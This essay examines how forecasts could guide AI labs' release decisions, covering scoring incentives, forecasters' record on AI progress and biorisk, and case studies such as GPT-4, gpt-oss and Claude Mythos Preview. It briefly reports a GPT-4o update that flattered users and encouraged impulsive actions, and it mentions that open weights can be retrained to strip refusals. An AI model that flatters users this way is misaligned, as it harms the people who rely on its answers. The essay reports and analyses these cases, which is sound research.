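The mayor can check the forecast whichever venue she picks, because her choice doesn't affect the weather. The method is of limited use for a release decision, which can affect the outcomes the lab wants forecast. A lab could use it for facts that its decision won't change, such as whether a rival has already trained a comparable model. To get honest forecasts of what a release would cause, the lab would have to combine the method with something like random choice.

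The lab also has to know how large the forecaster's stake in the decision is. Boutilier shows that when a decision-maker knows the stake only roughly, the size of the uncertainty limits how much the forecaster can gain by lying. But even a small gain can make a large lie worthwhile, because the penalty for a moderate error is small under squared-error scoring. If the lab pays $1,000 per unit of score, misreporting a probability by 10 percentage points costs a forecaster only $10 on average. If an employee could gain up to $1,000 by lying, the lab would have to pay $100,000 per unit to keep misreports below 10 percentage points. In the rival example, an error of that size would be two-thirds of the estimated 15-percentage-point effect of waiting.

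*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) proves the stricter result that a decision-maker who doesn't know the expert's stake and asks only for beliefs can guarantee exact honesty only by ignoring the forecast when choosing. Suppose one employee would gain $500 from a launch and another would gain $600. If they give the same forecast, the lab has to offer them the same payments, which can't cancel both stakes. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) likewise concludes that the random-choice remedy isn't available when the stake is part of the forecaster's makeup.

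A lab would do better to keep people with large stakes off the forecasting team and have them brief it instead. They could still slant the briefing, but the forecasters can question them and look for other evidence.

### Could a lab leave a launch to chance?

Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep a promise to choose at random. They give the example of a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior".

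The promise is much worse when one of the options is unsafe. Suppose a lab believes that releasing a model would do $1 billion of harm on average and that waiting would do none. Keeping a 5% chance of release to get better forecasts would do an average of $50 million of harm. Cutting the chance to 0.1% lowers that to $1 million, but then the lab has to multiply the score for a release by 1,000. If releasing the model means publishing its weights, the lab can't take them back after an unlucky draw.

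Forecasters probably wouldn't believe the promise anyway. They have to believe that the lab might take any of the options, though they don't need to know the exact chance of each. If they expect the lab to cancel the launch when the draw picks the dangerous option, they have no reason to forecast that option carefully. A lab shouldn't make this promise, and it would gain little from making it without intending to keep it.

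The situation is different if the lab chooses at random among options it already considers acceptable. Suppose it would accept either of two launch dates, one worth $100 million and the other $98 million. Choosing the less valuable date 5% of the time costs $100,000 on average and exposes nobody to a risk the lab had rejected. An outside auditor could make the draw in public so the lab couldn't quietly repeat it. The theorem then applies to every option in the draw.

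However, the same forecasts must not decide which options enter the draw. Suppose the lab admits any plan with a forecast of at least 50%, and a forecaster believes that plan C has a 30% chance of success. An honest report keeps C out, so the forecaster earns nothing for it. Reporting 50% gets C into the draw and adds 0.75 to the forecaster's expected score, so the lab would be paying forecasters to exaggerate a bad plan's chances. If the lab charged them for errors instead, they would have a motive to forecast below 50% to avoid being scored on a plan.

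The lab should therefore decide what is acceptable using safety tests and the judgment of people whose pay doesn't depend on these scores. If it also wants forecasts about an option that is too dangerous to include in the draw, it can use reciprocal scoring or pay a flat fee. Forecasters paid a flat fee have no reason to lie, though they also have no reason to work hard.

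## How accurate forecasters have been about AI

Honest forecasters can still be wrong about AI. Superforecasters mostly earned their records on politics, wars and prices, where the recent past is usually a good guide. An AI release instead affects what AI models can do, how people misuse them, when rivals launch and how the public reacts.

### Faster progress than forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered human extinction and other catastrophes, also included short-run questions. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made their forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI.

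The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed overall by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

On AI, however, both groups expected much slower progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four things that happened:

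| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters' errors were closer to one mistake than to four. A single surprise that forecasters considered 10% likely wouldn't prove much. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

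More worryingly, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Alexander, who talked to people at the institute in November 2026. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, but it had solved one by November. Alexander picked this example because the forecast failed, and some of the experts doubt that there is a general problem.

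One likely cause is the habit of expecting little change, which works well on most other subjects. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time", but this has been poor advice for forecasting AI benchmarks since 2022.

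The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. A lab could therefore start with the trend and ask forecasters to justify any departure from it.

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, but that is not enough reason for a lab to trust them over superforecasters on AI. Experts may expect fast progress in whatever they study, which happened to be right for AI. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, where they did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

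Underestimating the pace of AI can also distort the estimated effect of a release. Suppose a rival that is close to ready has a 95% chance of launching within nine months whatever the lab does, while a rival that is far from ready has a 40% chance if the lab releases now and a 20% chance if the lab waits. Forecasters who consider "close" and "far" equally likely will estimate that waiting cuts the chance of a launch from 67.5% to 57.5%. If there is really an 80% chance that the rival is close, waiting cuts it from 84% to 80%, a drop of 4 percentage points rather than 10.

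### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

Misuse is harder to forecast than benchmark scores, because the outcomes that labs fear most are rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability, and for scenarios with safeguards in place.

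| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers to the capability scenarios were similar. The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments.

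So far, events have tested only the forecasts about timing. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

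Nobody has tested the forecasts of the risk itself, and the outcome in 2028 will barely test them. A year without such an epidemic is at least 98% likely whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, and it would take about 250 such years in a row to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. A lab also can't settle the matter by trusting the people who were right about other things, because in the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of various long-term risks.

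A later survey casts some doubt on the 1.5%. An expert who held exactly the median views in the table could have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists, because the 0.3% already includes that possibility (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%). When AI did match them, this expert should have raised the estimate to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts some months after o3's result, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

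These forecasters were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's result. They may also have decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed. But a lab that had planned its safeguards around a fivefold increase in risk would have found that forecasters no longer predicted that increase once AI reached the threshold.

The safeguards forecast looks more useful for a release decision, but it covers a package of measures. On the median figures, the package removes about 90% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). It includes screening of DNA orders, which governments would have to impose, and AI safeguards such as protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and a requirement that all frontier models keep their weights closed. A lab deciding whether to publish one model's weights can't tell how much of the reduction would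 come from keeping those weights closed, particularly if its competitors publish theirs.

The question also has the same ambiguity that made an AI pause seem to cause disasters. Governments that have made screening mandatory may have done so because of a recent serious scare. The experts may have ignored that possibility and estimated only the safeguards' effect, but we can't tell from any outcome whether they did.

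### How much AI helped beginners in a lab

The same institute has tested a causal forecast about misuse against a randomized trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One randomly chosen group could use the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

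Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the success rate in each group. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, give these medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 |
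| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 |

Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work. The models could match virologists on a written test, yet they did not make beginners noticeably better at the practical tasks. An AI developer that adjusted its forecasters' estimates to correct for underestimating AI in general would have made this forecast less accurate.

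Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate, though they warn that the groups were small. The superforecasters' lead is much clearer on the success rates with and without AI than on the difference between those rates, which is what a lab needs to know. Judging by the difference between each group's median forecasts, the superforecasters overestimated AI's effect by about 9 points and the virologists by about 11. The virologists were closer in relative terms, since they expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double.

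The trial could have missed a small benefit. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the difference in success rates has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. Even so, the result is more than two standard errors from the superforecasters' forecast of 8 points and more than four from the overall forecast of 15.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. So they think a trial like this is informative about the danger, but that a fivefold increase in beginners' success would raise the risk less than fivefold.

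They also predicted that the group with AI would have a 7% success rate if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because they stay very close to a result based on four people and the models have improved a lot since mid-2025.

The trial also makes the wrong comparison for a lab planning a release. It compares people who have AI with people who have none, but people without access to the lab's new model can use a competitor's. The release might add less risk than the trial's design would measure, or more if the new model can do something that no other model can.

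It is also only one trial, in one field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls it an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability would help with a step in a cyberattack. Participants found it promising that AI models role-playing experts can give risk estimates that correlate highly with human experts' estimates. But a model that reproduced the virologists' forecasts perfectly would have predicted a 40% success rate with AI, when the actual rate was 5.2%.

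### AI forecasters against professionals

AI forecasters have improved quickly on ordinary questions. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems, has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places. In September, an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places.

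Luck can affect the result a lot when there are only fifty questions. The standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) still had a person in second place less than a month before the win. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now considers it close.

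Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters answer the same questions and each team combines its answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 on questions from May to August 2026, a gap well within the range of chance.

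Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every AI forecaster that summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 AI forecasters scored −12.08, so a lab would do better to combine a few good ones than to average every system it can find.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the questions used in ForecastBench, the benchmark on which AI models seem to have caught up with superforecasters. One of these questions is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone can settle with a sports database. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in whether AI models can match them. But the objection is relevant to a lab, because no such database covers its questions about misuse and competitors.

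### What a good score on ordinary questions leaves out

Even a perfect record on ordinary questions wouldn't show that a forecaster can estimate the effects of a decision. Suppose a lab will toss a coin to decide whether to release or wait, and three forecasters correctly say that there is a 60% chance of a rival launch within nine months. The first believes the chance is 65% if the lab releases and 55% if it waits. The second believes it is 60% either way. The third believes it is 50% if the lab releases and 70% if it waits. All three would get the same score on this question, even though they disagree about what the lab should do.

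Success on ordinary questions doesn't automatically carry over even to conditional ones. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander talked to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement. They hoped to have a better measurement within a few months.

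Those results are for AI models from late 2025, so they may well understate how well current models perform. In simulated worlds, newer models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but often by the wrong amount.

AI forecasters have one practical advantage on causal questions. Removing confounding by asking about every combination of ten background facts would take the 2,048 questions counted earlier. No team of people would answer that many, but an AI forecaster could if someone paid for the computing. At least one company already tries something like this, according to Alexander, though nobody has studied how well it works. The forecaster also needs to know which facts matter and how likely each combination is. If it underestimates how advanced the rivals are, it will repeat that mistake in all 2,048 answers.

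### Rivals' launches and the public's reaction

The forecasts closest to what a lab needs are those of when rivals will release models and how many people will use a model after launch. Both resolve within months. A lab could build a record of its forecasters' accuracy by asking them about every major competitor and scoring their answers.

To forecast a rival's launch, forecasters have to predict both when the rival will build the model and when it will decide to release it. Someone who correctly predicted in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI would soon have a model like GPT-6.1 Astra could still have got the launch date wrong, because OpenAI held the model back in response to its own researchers' concerns. Forecasters will expect launches too late if they underestimate AI progress and too early if they overlook safety delays.

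The spring 2026 Metaculus tournament included at least one similar question, whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Like a launch, filing was the company's own decision. The tournament also covered elections, sports, space and many other subjects, so a forecaster's total score is only a rough guide to how well they predict what AI companies will do.

An AI forecaster's accuracy may depend on how a launch question is worded. In that tournament, the AI team scored −2.51 against the professionals on yes-or-no questions but +3.47 on numerical ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, with only 21 numerical questions. Still, a lab could easily ask an AI forecaster both whether a rival will launch within nine months and how many months the launch will take, then look into any disagreement between the answers.

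Such a record would still cover only the options the lab chose. The lab's forecasters might predict rivals' launch dates to within a few weeks without knowing whether those dates would have changed if the lab had waited six months.

Forecasters' skill is most likely to carry over to predicting public and political reactions. Superforecasters became known for answering political questions much like whether a legislature will pass a bill after a launch, or whether a government will ask the lab to restrict access. But these reactions depend partly on what the model turns out to do, so forecasters who underestimate the model may also underestimate how strongly politicians will respond, even if they understand the politicians well.

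## Release decisions that labs have made with counterfactual judgments

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked forecasters how different launch plans would affect its competitors. The GPT-4 system card covers their answers in one paragraph and a few footnotes. Other labs' release decisions have also depended on claims about what would happen if they chose differently, though the labs usually made those claims themselves.

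### What the GPT-4 forecasters predicted

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because of acceleration risk, the danger of intensifying a race among AI developers. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

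OpenAI chose the forecasters for their measured record in forecasting competitions, not their knowledge of AI. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits four employees with work on "acceleration forecasting": Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker.

The forecasters predicted how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The changes included its timing, how OpenAI communicated it and how OpenAI made money from the model. This sounds like a causal question. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, and the system card names two of them:

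- delaying the launch by a further six months, which would have meant about September 2023
- publicizing it more quietly than OpenAI had publicized GPT-3

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14 with a blog post and a live demonstration, and gave paying ChatGPT customers access the same day. It did not explain why it rejected the longer delay. It said recent launches had shown that keeping publicity quiet has limits when a model has new abilities that are easy to use. It didn't name those launches, but one was probably ChatGPT, which became very popular even though OpenAI had introduced it in November 2022 as a "research preview".

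OpenAI may still have taken the forecasts seriously and decided that the drawbacks of a delay outweighed the benefits. Launching in March was easy to defend if waiting six more months would have cut the chance of a harmful race by 1 percentage point, but much harder to defend if the reduction would have been 30 points. The system card gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so outsiders can't tell which situation OpenAI was in.

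It also leaves out the probabilities, the indicators, the number of forecasters and how much they agreed. OpenAI described its approach to forecasting acceleration as "still experimental".

### Trying to score the forecasts

Suppose one indicator had been the question from the invented example, whether a rival would launch a comparable model within nine months. For GPT-4, the nine months ended on December 14, 2023. On December 6, Google announced Gemini Ultra as a competitor to GPT-4, but the public couldn't use it until February 2024. The answer therefore depends on whether an announcement counts as a launch.

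"Comparable" is equally ambiguous. On the exam benchmark MMLU, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 when it was given five worked examples before each question. Google reported 83.7% for Gemini Ultra with five examples, but 90.0% with a method that used 32 attempts at each question. Even the outcomes that did occur are hard to score without the exact wording of OpenAI's indicators.

It is harder still to tell whether the launch caused what rivals did next. Each of these events in 2023 has a plausible explanation either way:

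| Date | What a rival did | If GPT-4's launch had a large effect | If it had a small effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Anthropic launched Claude | Anthropic hurried to avoid falling behind | Anthropic had already trained the model |
| March 16 | Baidu presented Ernie Bot | GPT-4 increased the pressure for a Chinese alternative | Baidu had announced its plans in February |
| March 21 | Google opened Bard to the public | Google reacted to GPT-4 within a week | Google had announced Bard in early February |
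| July 18 | Meta published the weights of Llama 2 | Meta wanted a free alternative to GPT-4 | Meta had released the first Llama to researchers in February |
| December 6 | Google announced Gemini | Google had merged its two AI labs five weeks after GPT-4's launch | ChatGPT had already alarmed Google in 2022 |

ChatGPT came out less than four months before GPT-4 and had already given all of these rivals a reason to hurry. This makes GPT-4's effect even harder to isolate, because proof that OpenAI sped up its rivals would not show how much of the speedup was due to GPT-4.

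More events of this kind wouldn't settle the question, because they would all come from the world in which OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March.

### Records that would have helped

OpenAI could have allowed a partial check by publishing the forecasters' probabilities for the launch it actually carried out, with precise questions and closing dates. Anyone could then have scored every forecast a year or two later. The scores would have shown how well the forecasters understood OpenAI's rivals, and bad scores would have been a reason to doubt their views on delay as well.

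The GPT-4 Technical Report shows that OpenAI knew how to make forecasts that could be checked. Before it finished training GPT-4, it registered predictions of how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from much smaller models. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It later reported that the predictions were very accurate for one group and nearly as good for most of the others, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI said it hoped that registering performance predictions before training would become a common goal in the field. It did not publish its acceleration forecasts in a form that could be checked this way.

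The best evidence about the effect itself would come from rivals' release schedules. If Google's schedule on March 13 listed Gemini for mid-2024 and its April schedule listed December 2023, GPT-4 would be a likely cause of the change. The closer together the two schedules were written, the fewer other explanations there would be. OpenAI couldn't have collected these records, but former employees, court cases or later interviews might reveal some of them.

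The system card also reports a separate OpenAI evaluation, which forecast that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. Sales and user numbers could show whether demand grew, but any growth would have the same two explanations as Ernie Bot.

### Three other releases

In each of the three releases below, the lab relied on its own comparison with what would have happened if it had chosen differently. None of the labs put a probability on its claim.

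| Release | The lab's counterfactual claim | How the lab expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, 2019 | Publishing the full model at once would allow more misuse and leave less time to prepare | In words |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI, 2025 | Publishing the weights would add little to what people could already do with other open models | As a comparison of test scores |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, 2026 | A general release would arm attackers, while a restricted one would give defenders a head start | In words, later with a range of dates for rivals to catch up |

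OpenAI at first published only the smallest version of GPT-2. It acknowledged that others could reproduce the full model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model in August 2019. When OpenAI released the original that November, it had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions.

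A delay is easier to judge than most release decisions because the lab eventually releases the model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight, though he considers the concern highly reasonable at the time. If the full model did no great harm after its release in November, it probably wouldn't have done much in February either. But the nine months of preparation might have prevented some harm, and the lack of great harm after November doesn't rule this out.

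In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Since attackers can retrain a model once they have its weights, OpenAI's researchers first tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. In biology it was at most slightly better than the open-weight models other developers had already published. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

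OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was a big improvement on the reasoning about GPT-2, because OpenAI measured what people could already get elsewhere. It still had to infer how people would behave. A model with ordinary test scores could add risk if it is easier to run than its competitors or if far more people hear about it. The test also compared gpt-oss only with models that existed in the summer of 2025. The release would have mattered even less if another developer had been about to publish a stronger model, and more if other developers had been about to stop publishing weights.

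### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview depended much more on timing. In April 2026 the company gave the model to 11 partner organizations and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, who tested the model at Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that its ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks concerned them most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to less careful developers, so defenders had to start at once.

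The benefit of holding back a model depends on how soon attackers could get a similar one elsewhere. If a general release would do *h* dollars of extra harm a month, and attackers could get a comparable model after *T* months anyway, restricting the model prevents about *h* × *T* dollars of harm. If *h* were, hypothetically, $500 million, that would be about $3 billion if attackers would have to wait six months and $6 billion if they would have to wait twelve.

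Several people estimated *T*, or something close to it:

- Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.
- Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said on June 2 that it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.
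- Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend in AI models' cybersecurity abilities. A model exactly on the trend would have reached the same level around November 2026.

The estimates are fairly close to each other, and they can be checked against what happens. But Anthropic didn't say how many companies count as "many", how good a model must be to belong to the class, or how confident it was. Its range runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so that period had only just begun by early December.

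The estimates also measure different things. Attackers gain little from a rival's model if the rival restricts access too. On the day Anthropic announced the restriction, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model and would also offer it only to a small set of companies (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). If this is right, one rival had already almost caught up, but *T* might still have been long. The timing also suggests that OpenAI didn't build its model in response to the announcement, though the announcement could have affected how OpenAI released the model.

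Anthropic's own plans were also hard to forecast. In its June 2 post, it said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards prevented ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A forecaster who assumed in April that the restriction would last a year would have compared the wrong options, because the actual alternative to an immediate general release was a general release with safeguards about two months later.

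In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) said the decision had given defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws. This claim is a counterfactual forecast in the strict sense. Anthropic's main evidence is that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

That number doesn't measure the effect of the restriction, because many more defenders would have had the model after a general release, and they would have found some of the same flaws. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Suppose defenders fixed 3,000 of the 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and would have fixed 1,000 in time after a general release. The restriction would then have protected users from 2,000 flaws.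 Anthropic could count the 3,000 with its partners' help, but it would have to estimate the 1,000.

I think the restriction probably helped, because attackers could have used the model from the first day of a general release, while fixing software takes weeks or months.

 The evidence is much weaker on how large the benefit was.

Anthropic's system card attributes the restriction to the model's large increase in capabilities. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. One commenter took this to mean that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. Another replied that Anthropic had simply identified a specific threat that called for a limited release.

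### When a rival has already released

Some labs' safety frameworks do contain counterfactual judgments, in clauses about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists:

- **OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework let OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
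- **Anthropic.** The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed something similar if a competitor had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. The reasoning was that Anthropic's model would then add little risk.
- **Meta.** Its February 2025 framework asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which means comparing it with the other tools an attacker could use.

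System cards also make such comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk "compared to existing models", but did not specify whether these were OpenAI's own models or its rivals'. The difference matters because OpenAI can withdraw or restrict its own hosted models, but not anyone else's.

Even after a rival releases a model, a lab can't observe what attackers would do if it withheld its own. It has to judge whether they would use the rival's model instead and do as much damage with it. Anthropic's clause could also require a forecast of whether a rival would soon pass the threshold, because it covered rivals that were about to pass it as well as those that already had.

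These clauses are reasonable for one lab but can add up badly. Here are invented chances of a major cyberattack within a year:

| | Rival withholds its model | Rival releases its model |
|---|---|---|
| Lab withholds its model | 2% | 6% |
| Lab releases its model | 6% | 7% |

If the rival has released its model, the lab adds only 1 point of risk by doing the same. The rival can reason the same way about the lab, so each can truthfully call its own contribution small, although together they have raised the risk by 5 points. If both decide at the same time, and each releases because it expects the other to, their decisions make both forecasts correct.

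The lab may also have partly caused the rival's release. If GPT-4's launch led other companies to release their models sooner, OpenAI could then count those models among the "existing models" against which it compared its next release. A lab that speeds up its rivals can therefore make its later releases look safer, and the harm from the acceleration won't appear in any of its marginal-risk assessments.

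## Which release choices forecasts can improve, and how accurate they must be

Whether a lab can test a release choice largely determines what it can gain from forecasts and how well it can check them. A lab can try a new safeguard setting on half of its users and compare them with the other half, but it can't run that kind of test on publishing a model's weights, because published weights are available to everyone.

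### What a lab can test

| Kind of choice | Examples | What the lab can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The lab can randomize it across users or regions | A safeguard setting, a feature, the order of access | The average effect on users |
| The lab can take it in steps and watch early indicators | Wider access, with misuse reports and rivals' launch dates as indicators | What followed each step, while there is still time to stop |
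| The lab makes it once | Publishing the weights, a six-month delay | What followed the option it took, too late to choose again |

Labs already run experiments of the first kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests in which a small number of ChatGPT users try a new version of a model before everyone else. When a lab can measure an effect in a week, it needs forecasters mainly to suggest which changes to test and what a test might miss.

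In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o because users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The update flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout and admitted that launching it had been "the wrong call". The user test had measured whether people liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good for them.

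An experiment can also mislead a lab when the treatment of one group affects the other, which researchers call a spillover. Suppose a lab gives half of its users a strict cybersecurity safeguard that stops every attack, and the other half a loose one that stops none. Each half contains 100 people who want to carry out one attack each. Of the 100 under the strict safeguard, 40 get access to an account with the loose one and use it to attack.

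If the lab counts attacks by the account they came from, it finds none under the strict setting and 140 under the loose one. If it counts them by victim, and attackers choose victims equally from both halves, it finds 70 in each half and concludes that the safeguard does nothing. The true effect is 100 attacks prevented in each half. Randomizing whole regions would reduce account borrowing, but it would leave few regions to compare, and online attackers cross borders easily.

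A lab could also randomize the order of access. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. If more businesses qualify than a lab can admit in the first week, it could draw lots and compare how many flaws the early and late groups fix. This comparison would understate the value of early access, because a business that fixes shared software also protects the late group.

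When a lab can't randomize, it can often release a model in stages. Before each stage, forecasters could give a range for the number of confirmed misuse cases in the first month. If they expect at most 40 and the lab finds 90, it has a good reason to stop and investigate. The forecasting question has to specify how the lab will look for misuse, because better monitoring finds more cases.

A delay can also have a review date. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if its progress on safety and security by then was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Forecasters could make scorable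 predictions about whether Anthropic will meet specific safety targets by January. The results still wouldn't show what rivals would have done if Anthropic had started training in November.

Published weights are the hardest case because everyone who downloads them has a complete copy, which still works if the lab deletes the original. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could retrain such a model to get around its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

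This makes publishing too early a much worse mistake than publishing too late. Suppose publishing would bring $10 million of benefits a month, but there is a 5% chance that another month of testing would reveal a danger that would otherwise do $1 billion of harm. Waiting costs $10 million and avoids $50 million of expected harm. A lab with the same doubts about a hosted model might reasonably launch it, because it could withdraw the model within days of seeing trouble.

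### What 65% accuracy is worth

In the trials discussed earlier, individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so at that accuracy a lab following an expert's choice would gain, on average, an extra 15% of the difference in value between its two options. If the options differ by $100 million, that is $15 million, far more than the forecasts would cost.

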